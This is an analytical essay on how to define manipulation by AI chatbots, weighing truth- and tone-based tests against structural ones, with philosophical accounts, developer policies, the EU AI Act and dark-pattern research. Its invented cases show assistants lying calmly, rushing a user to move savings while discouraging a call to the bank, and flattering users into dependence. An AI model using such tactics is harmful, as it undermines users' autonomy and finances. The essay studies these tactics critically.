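# Defining manipulative AI behaviour by the actions it pressures users toward

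## What it means to define manipulation by the choice it imposes

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or works against it, whereas ordinary persuasion gives the person reasons to weigh. Philosophers still disagree about what makes influence manipulative. AI chatbots have made that disagreement a practical problem, because developers want to measure how often their chatbots manipulate users and legislators want to forbid it. Both need a rule that separates manipulative messages from merely persuasive ones.

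Under a content-based definition, the kind most people think of first, influence is manipulative because its statements are false or misleading, or its tone is improper. Under a structural definition, it is manipulative because of the decision structure, meaning the conditions under which the person has to choose: how much time they have, what options they have, whom they may consult, what they can check, and what happens if they refuse or leave. The two definitions usually agree in everyday fraud, because swindlers both lie to people and rush them. Four invented conversations separate false or improper content from pressure on the choice.

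Case A is a calm falsehood. A user asks an assistant whether the government's deposit guarantee covers a certain savings product. The assistant falsely says that it does. It sets no deadline and suggests the user think it over at the weekend.

In Case B, the ten-minute transfer, every factual statement the assistant makes is true. It warmly tells a user that another account pays a higher rate than theirs and that the offer closes at three o'clock, in ten minutes. It asks the user to move their savings before then and not to ring the bank, whose staff would try to talk them out of it.

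In Case C, a user types that their carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and asks what could have set it off. The assistant tells them to leave the house now, call the emergency services from outside, and look things up later.

In Case D, the flatterer, an assistant praises a user's insight and taste for weeks but never presses for a decision. By the end, the user routinely follows its advice about money and friends without being prompted.

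### How truth and tone sort the cases

The calm falsehood fails a test of truth, but the ten-minute transfer passes, partly because "Move the money by three" and "don't ring the bank" are requests, which are neither true nor false. Someone checking that conversation sentence by sentence finds nothing to object to.

A defender of the content-based view could reasonably reply that true statements often mislead people. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan, knowing that everyone will. Similarly, "don't ring the bank" implies that the bank has nothing useful to say, so a test wide enough to cover implications might catch case B. But the checker would then have to find out what the bank would have said. If the bank would have said nothing useful, the transfer passes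 again, although the user faced the same ten minutes and the same request to stay off the phone.

Tone is a worse test. The assistants in A, B and D are all courteous, and the only one that sounds frightening is trying to get somebody out of a house full of gas. A crude tone test would therefore clear the transfer and flag the gas warning. Penalising flattery as well would catch the flatterer, but also a good deal of harmless encouragement.

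### The three structural features

A structural test needs its terms fixed before anyone can run it. Three features of a decision structure matter here.

- Urgency is a stated or implied deadline for acting. The deadline may be true or false.
- Foreclosed deliberation means making it hard to refuse, postpone, compare options or leave. Chatbots already do a version of this at the end of conversations: Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports research in which they used guilt and the fear of missing out to keep people chatting after they had tried to say goodbye.
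- Blocked verification means discouraging or preventing a person from checking a claim or asking someone independent.

The pressured action is the specific thing the AI pushes the user to do, such as pay, sign, disclose information, stay in the conversation or cut off contact with someone. It needs its own name because the same ten-minute deadline is more serious when it applies to a user's life savings than when it applies to a restaurant booking.

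In practice the features occur together. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, warns that scammers "want you to act before you have time to think". It adds that a scammer on the phone may tell the victim not to hang up, which keeps up the time pressure and stops the victim from checking the story. Elsewhere the FTC tells consumers that anyone who pressures them to pay or hand over personal information is a scammer. This structural rule includes a short list of pressured actions, and consumers can apply it without knowing whether any of the caller's story is true. But the rule is meant for unexpected contacts, where wrongly hanging up on an honest caller does very little harm. A definition of manipulation also has to cover many settings where mistaking an honest party for a manipulator does more harm.

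Researchers who test AI models have begun to write similar rules. *CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark that scores models on fifteen manipulation strategies, including one named "False Urgency". The scoring rule for that strategy covers pressure of time or resources, through phrases such as "must act immediately", that deprives the user of time to reflect and cross-check. Despite the name, the rule does not require the deadline to be false, so read literally it would count the carbon monoxide alarm as manipulation.

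The alarm differs from the transfer in whether it sends the person to someone independent and in how easily the action can be undone. A real deadline doesn't distinguish them, because the savings offer really does close at three. Nor is the difference simply that the alarm leaves room for investigation. In its *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission tells people not to try to find the source of the gas, to move outside immediately, and then to call the emergency services. For the first few minutes that is advice against checking, but it sends the person straight to someone independent, while the assistant in case B rules out the independent party by name. A person who leaves the house over a faulty alarm can also walk back in, whereas a person who has emptied a savings account may not be able to undo it.

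| Case | Test of truth | Test of tone | Test of decision structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, calm falsehood | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| B, ten-minute transfer | Passes, unless the test covers implications | Passes | Fails on urgency and blocked verification |
| C, alarm | Passes | May fail for frightening bluntness | Fails on urgency; outside help stays open |
| D, flatterer | Passes, as far as anyone can call praise true or false | Passes, unless flattery counts against it | Passes |

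The bottom row should worry supporters of the structural view, because the flatterer is a realistic case. The preliminary research that Toronto Metropolitan University reports also found that AI models affirm users' actions 50 per cent more than other humans do, even when the actions could do harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, uses a scale that runs from users who treat the AI as a tool or a peer and disagree freely to users who submit to it as a "sovereign or divine authority". A separate scale for reliance ends with people who cannot get through a day without the AI. Both scales grade the state of the user, and neither includes deadlines or demands. Detecting case D probably requires a measure of this kind, because no single message in the conversation imposes a choice.

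### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

A structural definition of manipulation has to distinguish it from several related concepts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" as the broad term for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it into narrower categories.

Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. An assistant would be persuading rationally if it set out the new account's rate and terms and then waited. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by inventing the rate. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which they define as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Coercion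 forcibly restricts what the person can decide. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes it as offering "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent physical threat. Nudging changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all available. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level, and notes that people still disagree about whether some nudges manipulate.

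Pressure like that in case B falls somewhere between a nudge and coercion. The user can still ring the bank, but would lose the offer and have to go against a friendly request, which makes the option less attractive. Some well-known commercial designs also fall between the two. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* points to subscriptions that are hard to cancel, a standard dark pattern (a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the designer's benefit) that gives no reasons, doesn't deceive, and doesn't restrict options enough to count as coercion. A structural definition therefore has to separate manipulation from both nudging and coercion, and both distinctions are matters of degree.

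Many writers also require that the target not notice the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that often operates covertly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual expert definition as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to identify the harmful kind. Judging by covertness reverses the structural verdict on two of the test cases. The assistant in case B no longer counts as manipulative, because it is open about what it wants and when, while the flatterer now does, because people miss that kind of influence.

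### Why language models make the question harder

A countdown timer on a shopping site looks much the same to every visitor, and an inspector can photograph it, but a language model generates new pressure in each conversation. One user might get a deadline and another an appeal to guilt, so there is no fixed design to inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to treat this as a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its tactics to the user's replies in real time, long conversations let it move a person in steps too small to notice, and people review hardly any of the enormous number of exchanges.

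Intentions are also hard to establish. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends an effect when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Applying the formal versions of this idea generally requires access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are implicit in a language model and difficult to extract. Between humans, the best proof of deceit is to catch a person acting against what they profess to believe, but a model that only chats takes no separate actions to compare with its words, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes. There may also be no intention to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could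 settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human, even though nobody chose them because they were manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same difficulty for any account of manipulation as deliberate trickery.

This is a reason to prefer definitions that don't depend on intent, but not a reason to prefer structure to truth, since a reader can establish that a statement is false without looking inside the model that produced it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) already proposed a definition without intent, under which a model can manipulate by making the human face "a cost from the agent" for not complying. That wording may not cover Case B, where the bank imposes the cost of waiting and the assistant only mentions it.

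The argument that does favour structure is that outsiders can detect it more easily. A reviewer needs only the transcript to notice that an assistant asked someone to move money in ten minutes and not to ring the bank, but must look up the terms of the savings product to fault the calm falsehood. Bengio and colleagues point out that training models to be truthful requires developers to define the "thorny concept" of truth and can end up rewarding subtler deception. But they find a similar problem with monitoring for manipulation, which requires a definition of manipulation and access to the conversations. Transcripts also leave out relevant facts, such as whether an equally good offer opens tomorrow in case B. In case C, the assistant's instruction to get out is innocent only because an alarm is really sounding. If the assistant itself had announced the gas leak, the same instruction could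 be a burglar's trick.

The truth-based side also has an answer to the transfer. Tarsney discusses a 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements they should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A user could then get a second opinion from the system itself by asking whether a day of independent research would change their mind. In case B that question takes seconds, and a truthful assistant could not answer it with a false reassurance. Tarsney doubts that this is enough, because people reading an advert have nobody to ask, an unwary user may not think of the question, and a capable system might subtly discourage it. Discouraging the question is blocked verification, so the truth-based safeguard depends on at least one structural condition, that the user stays free to ask.

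### Sufficient, necessary, or only evidence

"Manipulation should be defined by structure" can mean three different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

It could mean that structure is sufficient, so that an AI system manipulates someone whenever it pushes them towards an action by creating urgency, preventing deliberation or blocking verification, even if what it says is true and things turn out well. The alarm is the obvious difficulty. A less obvious one is a version of case B in which the transfer is the best financial decision the user ever makes. For Tarsney, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move people away from the choice they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", with all the available relevant information and adequate time to deliberate. The assistant in case B limits both, but if the user would have endorsed the transfer anyway,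 Tarsney's definition does not count what it says as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people as a process, whether or not a bad outcome follows, and anyone who agrees with them has less reason to excuse the assistant. The two views differ on whether the wrong lies in how a person chose or in what they chose.

It could mean that structure is necessary, so that nothing counts as manipulation without at least one of the three features. Cases A and D are both evidence against this. One could answer Case A by calling it a plain lie and denying that lies are manipulation, though that means rejecting the classification Akbulut and colleagues use. That answer doesn't work for the flatterer in Case D. One could stretch "decision structure" to include weeks of accumulated habit, but a term that broad might cover any long friendship.

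It could also mean only that structure is good evidence, with pressure a sign that whatever does make an influence manipulative is probably present. Evidence can be useful despite many counterexamples, any one of which would refute a definition, so the dispute would be about error rates. It would depend on how many urgent messages are honest warnings like C, how many manipulators never hurry anyone, and whether checking facts would work better for the same effort. The answers will vary with the setting, since honest urgency is common on a medical advice line and rare in unsolicited investment offers. The three features also need not be treated alike. A deadline might be only a warning sign, while telling someone not to ask anybody else might be enough to establish manipulation.

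## How philosophers, AI developers and the EU define manipulation

Philosophers debated the roles of truth and pressure in manipulation long before chatbots existed, mostly using examples such as sulking partners, pushy doctors and Shakespeare's Iago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, tricking the target, or putting pressure on the target. A content-based definition is closest to the trickery family and a structural one to the pressure family, but neither matches exactly.

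### Influence that bypasses reason

An influence literally bypasses reason if it works without any deliberation, as people once imagined subliminal advertising did. Defining manipulation this way excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip, for example, is still thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the most influential weaker version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

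*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) explains why concealment is useful in defining manipulation. If an influence is open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it when the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion when the target goes along unwillingly. Manipulation is then at risk of no longer being a separate category. Susser and colleagues avoid this problem by treating persuasion and coercion as open and manipulation as hidden.

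Klenk still rejects the definition, because a lot of manipulation is open. In one of his examples, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. Nagging is even more open. Some philosophers have tried saying that the manipulator's intentions are hidden, rather than the influence, but everyone in the house knows that a teenager who nags for a phone intends to get one.

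Klenk's other objection uses the example of a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through the tactic, so whether manipulation took place depends on how alert the buyer was. Defenders of the view could count failed attempts as well, but Susser and colleagues explicitly require success. Anyone reviewing chatbot transcripts would then have to know which users noticed a tactic before judging it, even if they all received the same message.

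Under the hidden-influence view, the assistant in the ten-minute transfer (case B) is manipulative only if it hides something, such as a commission. Once it discloses the commission, it is no longer manipulative by that definition, even though it still gives the user ten minutes to act and tells them not to ring the bank.

Looser accounts in this family hold that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility could cover even the version of case B in which the transfer is an excellent financial decision, if the user made it mainly to please a friendly assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the concern that "reasons" is ambiguous in such accounts. Moving the money may be reasonable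 given only what the user knows at ten to three, but it may be unreasonable given everything the bank could have told them.

### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow the person's own view of what they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and direct attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move one of the levers away from its ideal setting.

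Noggle's account covers much more than false statements. Iago, for example, persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely through insinuation and irrelevant "evidence". Deliberately leaving out relevant information also counts, so the account can classify the request not to ring the bank as manipulation, provided the bank had something relevant to say. The carbon monoxide alarm (case C) is not manipulative, because fear is the right emotion when the alarm is sounding and it directs attention to the door. The flatterer (case D) manipulates if the praise leaves the user with more faith in their own taste, or in the assistant, than either deserves.

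Other trickery theorists define manipulation slightly differently. Claudia Mills says a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill adds that the resulting lapse must typically be against the target's interests, so the profitable version of case B would probably not count as manipulation. For Noggle and Mills, the manipulator has to regard the belief or reason as faulty, while Jason Hanna judges it by an objective standard.

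This disagreement matters for language models. Suppose the assistant in the calm falsehood (case A) had the wrong information about the deposit guarantee. By Noggle's and Mills's standard, it made a mistake but didn't manipulate anyone, because it wasn't trying to cause a belief it took to be false. A reviewer who sees only the false statement can't tell whether it was a mistake or manipulation.

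Open pressure is a problem here too. Janice's father sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is moving her emotions towards the ideal. Noggle can explain some open tactics, as in his example of Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn, hoping she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. But Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives harder cases. Mark, a dreadful cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at a fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. Carola may be right to believe Mark, and her alarm may be entirely proportionate. Similarly, a parent who finally buys the phone may have judged correctly that some peace is worth the money.

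### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail are the central examples for the third family. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, imagine a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to keep on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but possible, and Faden and her co-authors call such in-between cases manipulation. Joel Feinberg likewise arranges influences on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation towards the gentler end.

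Michael Kligman and Charles Culver call influence manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead sets out to get agreement by exploiting whichever of that person's motives will produce it. They call it coercive when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

Case B fits these descriptions fairly well. The alarm is harder to classify, because "leave the house now" is more forceful than anything in the savings conversation, and anyone judging by force alone would consider it worse. Kligman and Culver can excuse it because the assistant is sincerely trying to get the user to do what the user would think sensible. But that excuse depends on the assistant's intention, which is hard to establish for a language model.

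People can manipulate others without pressure, by lying calmly or flattering them, which is the main reason most pressure theorists don't offer pressure as a complete definition of manipulation. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates mostly by insinuation, and a good theory of manipulation should include him. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore treats the pressure view as claiming that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation, but perhaps not necessary.

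Even sufficiency is doubtful if "pressure" covers all unwelcome insistence. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after the other person has asked them to stop is certainly pressing, but the encyclopedia doesn't think that this amounts to manipulation. (It raises the example against Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence people.)

What these philosophers mean by pressure also only partly matches the three structural features. They mostly mean a penalty that the influencer attaches to refusing, such as guilt or a doctor's displeasure. Foreclosed deliberation often involves such a penalty. Urgency does only sometimes, since a third party may have set the deadline, as in case B. Blocked verification fits badly, because a user who ignores "don't ring the bank" faces almost no penalty. The request does harm by keeping information from the user,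 which trickery theorists explain better. A supporter of the structural definition therefore needs arguments from more than one family of theories.

Some trickery theorists would reject the structural approach. In a footnote, Noggle hesitates to call it "manipulation" when someone arranges another person's circumstances to leave them few options, and suggests "maneuvering" instead. He writes that the difference is roughly that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Mills also reserves "manipulation" for influences on a person's inner state. If they are right, a deadline or a missing exit might be objectionable without being manipulative.

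According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone has successfully distinguished acting on a person's mind from changing their situation. A threat to end a friendship changes the target's options, but it also acts directly on their feelings. Iago clearly manipulates Othello by planting a handkerchief, though this changes only Othello's surroundings. The distinction is even harder to draw in a chat window, because the assistant's messages act on the user's mind and also make up most of the situation in which the user is deciding.

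### Attempts to cover both trickery and pressure

The simplest way to cover both is to join them with "or". Joel Rudinow began a 1978 paper with the thesis that people manipulate by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure manipulates only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final version mentions only deception and playing on weakness. That version handles the test cases well, since the falsehood is deception if it is deliberate, the flatterer plays on vanity, and the alarm involves neither.

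In Case B, the deadline plays on a weakness if the assistant has noticed that this user panics about missing out, but perhaps not if it uses the same closing line on everybody. The standard objection to any "or" definition is that it doesn't explain why trickery and pressure count as the same kind of thing.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief or an akratic action, meaning one taken against the person's own better judgement. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically.

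The weak point is the claim about akrasia (acting against one's better judgement), which the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as unsettled. If Carola thinks Mark really will hurt himself, she may judge that eating the food is best. A user who moves the money within ten minutes needn't be acting against their better judgement either, because they may not have had time to form one. Noggle could reply that the rushed judgement is itself a mistake, but if the transfer was a good idea, it is hard to say what the mistake was.

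Klenk looks for the common factor in what the manipulator fails to care about. On his account, which he calls careless influence, manipulation has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

So a manipulator has to want an effect but doesn't have to intend to deceive, harm or manipulate. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true. His example is a meditation app that sends notifications. The notifications are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase engagement and would have done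 so whether or not they helped users in this way.

Klenk's account classifies all four test cases plausibly, though each classification depends on why the assistant chose its method. Mentioning the better savings rate gives the user a reason to switch, but asking them not to ring the bank gives them no reason and probably keeps them from learning some.

| Account | A, calm falsehood | B, ten-minute transfer | C, alarm | D, flatterer |
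|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if the user can't easily find out | Only if the assistant hides a motive | No | Manipulation |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Manipulation, if deliberate | Only if the bank had something relevant to say | No | Manipulation, if it means to inflate the user's confidence |
| Pressure | No | Manipulation | No, if the assistant acts in good faith | No |
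| Deception or weakness (Rudinow) | Manipulation, if deliberate | Only if it plays on a supposed weakness | No | Manipulation |
| Inducing mistakes (Noggle, 2020) | Manipulation, if deliberate | Only if the user makes a mistake | No | Manipulation, if misplaced trust is the aim |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulation, if careless about the user's reasons | Manipulation | No, if the assistant chose its words for the user's reasons | Manipulation, if the praise is there to keep the user engaged |

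The main objection to defining manipulation as careless influence is that the definition covers too much. Klenk accepts that it would include many ordinary sales, because sellers rarely aim to show buyers their reasons. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he even includes a politician who gives voters sound arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. He replies that "manipulation" needn't be a term of criticism, and that whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question. This is consistent, but a legislator would still need a second rule to decide which manipulation to forbid.

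AI makes the problem worse. Klenk suggested in 2021 that most AI systems might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, since they couldn't grasp causes. If that were true of today's chatbots, none of them could meet his standard for influence that isn't manipulative, and even the alarm in case C would fail. One way around this is to examine behaviour. Klenk proposes testing for carelessness by asking what the influencer would have done if the method had not revealed reasons. A tester could, for example, remove the real deadline from case B and see whether the model still hurries the user.

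Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them essential, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who defends a legal right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition will do if it picks out the cases that governments should regulate. AI companies have mostly taken this practical approach.

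### What AI developers have written

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's constitution* (January 2026), a long statement of values written primarily for the models themselves. Its material on influence is mostly about truth, with less about tone. Claude should not lie or create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. This could cover "don't ring the bank", if that instruction implies something misleading. Claude may put things kindly if the kindness doesn't mislead, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's ideal for emotions.

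The constitution also prohibits businesses that build products on Claude from instructing it to manipulate users against their interests, such as through false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats. In case B, the deadline is real, so it isn't false urgency, and if the new account is better, the transfer may not be against the user's interests.

A broader rule against bypassing someone's rational agency might still apply. So might the constitution's rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. But that rule of thumb works best against hidden influence, and the assistant in case B has already disclosed nearly everything. The constitution deals with the flatterer separately by warning against sycophancy and encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection.

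OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes among its red lines a commitment not to allow the company's models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the red lines are unchanged. The red line treats manipulation as something people might use the models for, and it doesn't settle whether a particular reply to a particular user is manipulative.

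OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, and the reorganised Spec arranges its guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The first of these values concerns truth, and the second is the nearest to a structural value. Much of the detailed guidance on style, and therefore on tone, has gone. Mowshowitz regrets this because OpenAI treated "love humanity" as a matter of style.

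Mowshowitz quotes a passage that bears directly on case B. Under it, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to "an opportunity to think more deliberately". For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

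An assistant that followed this passage would tell the user in case B that waiting is an option. It also couldn't justify rushing the user by predicting that they would have agreed to the transfer anyway. The passage applies only "when appropriate", which presumably exempts the alarm, where an invitation to reflect would be unwelcome. The Spec's examples may not help the model much with borderline cases, though. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

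Google DeepMind's researchers have gone furthest towards a definition. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) call AI output manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making or autonomy. The word "likely" means that intent is not required. Unlike misrepresentation, exploiting biases need not involve anything false, and the paper lists altering the choice environment as a separate mechanism. A later definition by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind used in its experiments, brings back the word "deliberately".

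The company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's capabilities call for extra precautions, uses a different test. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. The threshold concerns how much a model could do, whether through lies, charm or deadlines. Rushing one person into giving up their savings would be far too small a harm to meet it.

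### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some AI manipulation illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied since February 2025 and covers selling, deploying and using AI systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, published in February 2025, the European Commission says that the prohibition applies only if every element of it is present.

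The system must use techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Deception covers much of what a content-based definition would. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but Recital 29, part of its explanatory preamble, describes techniques that impair people's autonomy without their awareness, or that people are aware of but can't control or resist. Open pressure can therefore qualify, so the EU has not adopted the hidden-influence view. But the user in case B could probably have resisted a friendly request not to ring the bank, so a court might find that the assistant's technique was not manipulative in this sense. The alarm isn't a manipulative technique on any sensible reading.

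**The objective or effect.** The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, a phrase derived from EU consumer law. Since an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. The word "purposefully" in the previous element, however, seems to require intent. The guidelines reduce this conflict by accepting that a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it to, for instance because it learned them from its training data or because the people whose feedback trained it rated them highly. Klenk's account would give a similar result if the developer had not cared how the system influenced people.

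Under the EU's definition, the distortion must lead a person to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed one. Blocked verification fits the impairment condition well, since a person who can't check a claim is less informed. Urgency fits it if there was something to find out and no time to do so. The requirement that the decision would have been different excludes the user in case B who would have moved the money anyway. Here the EU differs from philosophers who object to manipulation as a process, whatever the person chooses.

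The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, to that person, someone else or a group. Recital 29 mentions effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Losing a life's savings would presumably be enough, but a rushed decision to move them to a safe account with a better rate would not. The calm falsehood could meet this requirement if the uninsured product failed and the user lost the money, but a regulator would still have to show that the falsehood was a deceptive technique and not an ordinary error. In the flatterer's case, the harmful decision is difficult to identify. The user has made dozens of small decisions over several weeks, and the regulator would need to connect the praise to one that caused significant harm.

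## What dark-pattern taxonomies classify

Philosophers and legislators started with a definition of manipulation and tested it on examples. Researchers who study websites and apps first collected designs that annoyed or trapped people and sorted them into lists, and only later asked what the designs had in common. The lists are useful here because many of the designs on them don't involve telling the user anything false.

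### From Brignull's list to a three-level ontology

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that make people do things online that they didn't mean to do, such as buying something. By 2018 his website listed twelve patterns, including "sneak into basket", where a shop adds an item the customer didn't ask for, and "confirmshaming", where the button for declining an offer reads something like "No thanks, I hate saving money". The word "tricks" fits the first much better than the second, because customers can see what the shaming button does.

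Lewis and Vassileva (2024), in *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies*, point out that Brignull worked from personal observation, without a documented method. In 2018, Colin Gray and four co-authors tried to be more systematic. They collected examples that people had posted on Twitter and sorted them by the designer's strategy into five groups: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping sites, clustered the text with software, and reviewed the clusters by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types, some of which needed new categories: urgency, scarcity and "social proof" (messages about what other customers are doing).

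Regulators also wrote lists, sometimes inventing new names for patterns that already had one. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged 262 entries from academic, practitioner and regulatory lists into 64 patterns on three levels. The top level has five strategies:

- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that the user would want.
- Obstruction makes an action harder than it needs to be, to put people off taking it.
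- Interface interference gives some options prominence over others, or makes the others hard to find.
- Forced action makes users do something extra, such as registering, before they can carry on.
- Social engineering uses social pressure and common biases. Urgency, scarcity and shaming all belong to it.

The next two levels contain 25 middle-level patterns and 34 low-level ones. Obstruction, for example, includes the "roach motel", a service that is easy to get into and hard to leave. The roach motel includes the "immortal account", which the user can't delete. Each level has its own template for definitions. A top-level definition explains how a strategy limits the user's autonomy or free choice. A middle-level definition names an expectation that the pattern subverts. For the roach motel, the expectation is roughly that anyone who can join can also leave. A low-level definition ties this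 to something an inspector could see on the screen, such as a settings page with no delete button.

None of the templates includes the designer's intent. Gray and colleagues apply the term "dark pattern" to designs that distort people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, whatever the designer intended. This makes their ontology easier to apply to a language model than most of the philosophical accounts of manipulation.

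### What makes a pattern dark

A list of patterns doesn't explain why they are objectionable. Mathur and colleagues tried to fill this gap with five attributes, and gave each of their 15 types one or more of them:

- An asymmetric design puts unequal burdens on the options, for instance with a large button for accepting cookies and a refusal hidden on another page.
- A restrictive design removes options, for instance by letting people sign up only through an existing social media account.
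- A covert design hides how it influences the user. A shop might add a poor-value option that exists only to make another one look good.
- A deceptive design creates a false belief, by misstatement, misleading statement or omission.
- An information-hiding design obscures or delays something the user needs to know, such as a fee that appears only at the end of the checkout.

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, added a sixth attribute, disparate treatment, for designs that disadvantage one group of users, such as games that let richer players pay to skip ahead. In their classification, deceptive and information-hiding designs manipulate the flow of information to the user, and the other four types modify the user's set of choices, or "decision space".

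This is close to the division between content-based and structural definitions of manipulation, but it has two weaknesses. It counts covertness as a change to the decision space, which is odd because hiding an influence doesn't alter anyone's options. It also has no attribute that covers time. Mathur and colleagues classify countdown timers as partly covert, because some users don't notice that the timer is hurrying them, and sometimes deceptive, because some timers are false. They found that 157 of the 393 timers in their data were false. If a timer is accurate and the user knows what it is for, none of the attributes applies. The deadline in the ten-minute transfer (case B) is of this kind.

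### How many patterns depend on structure

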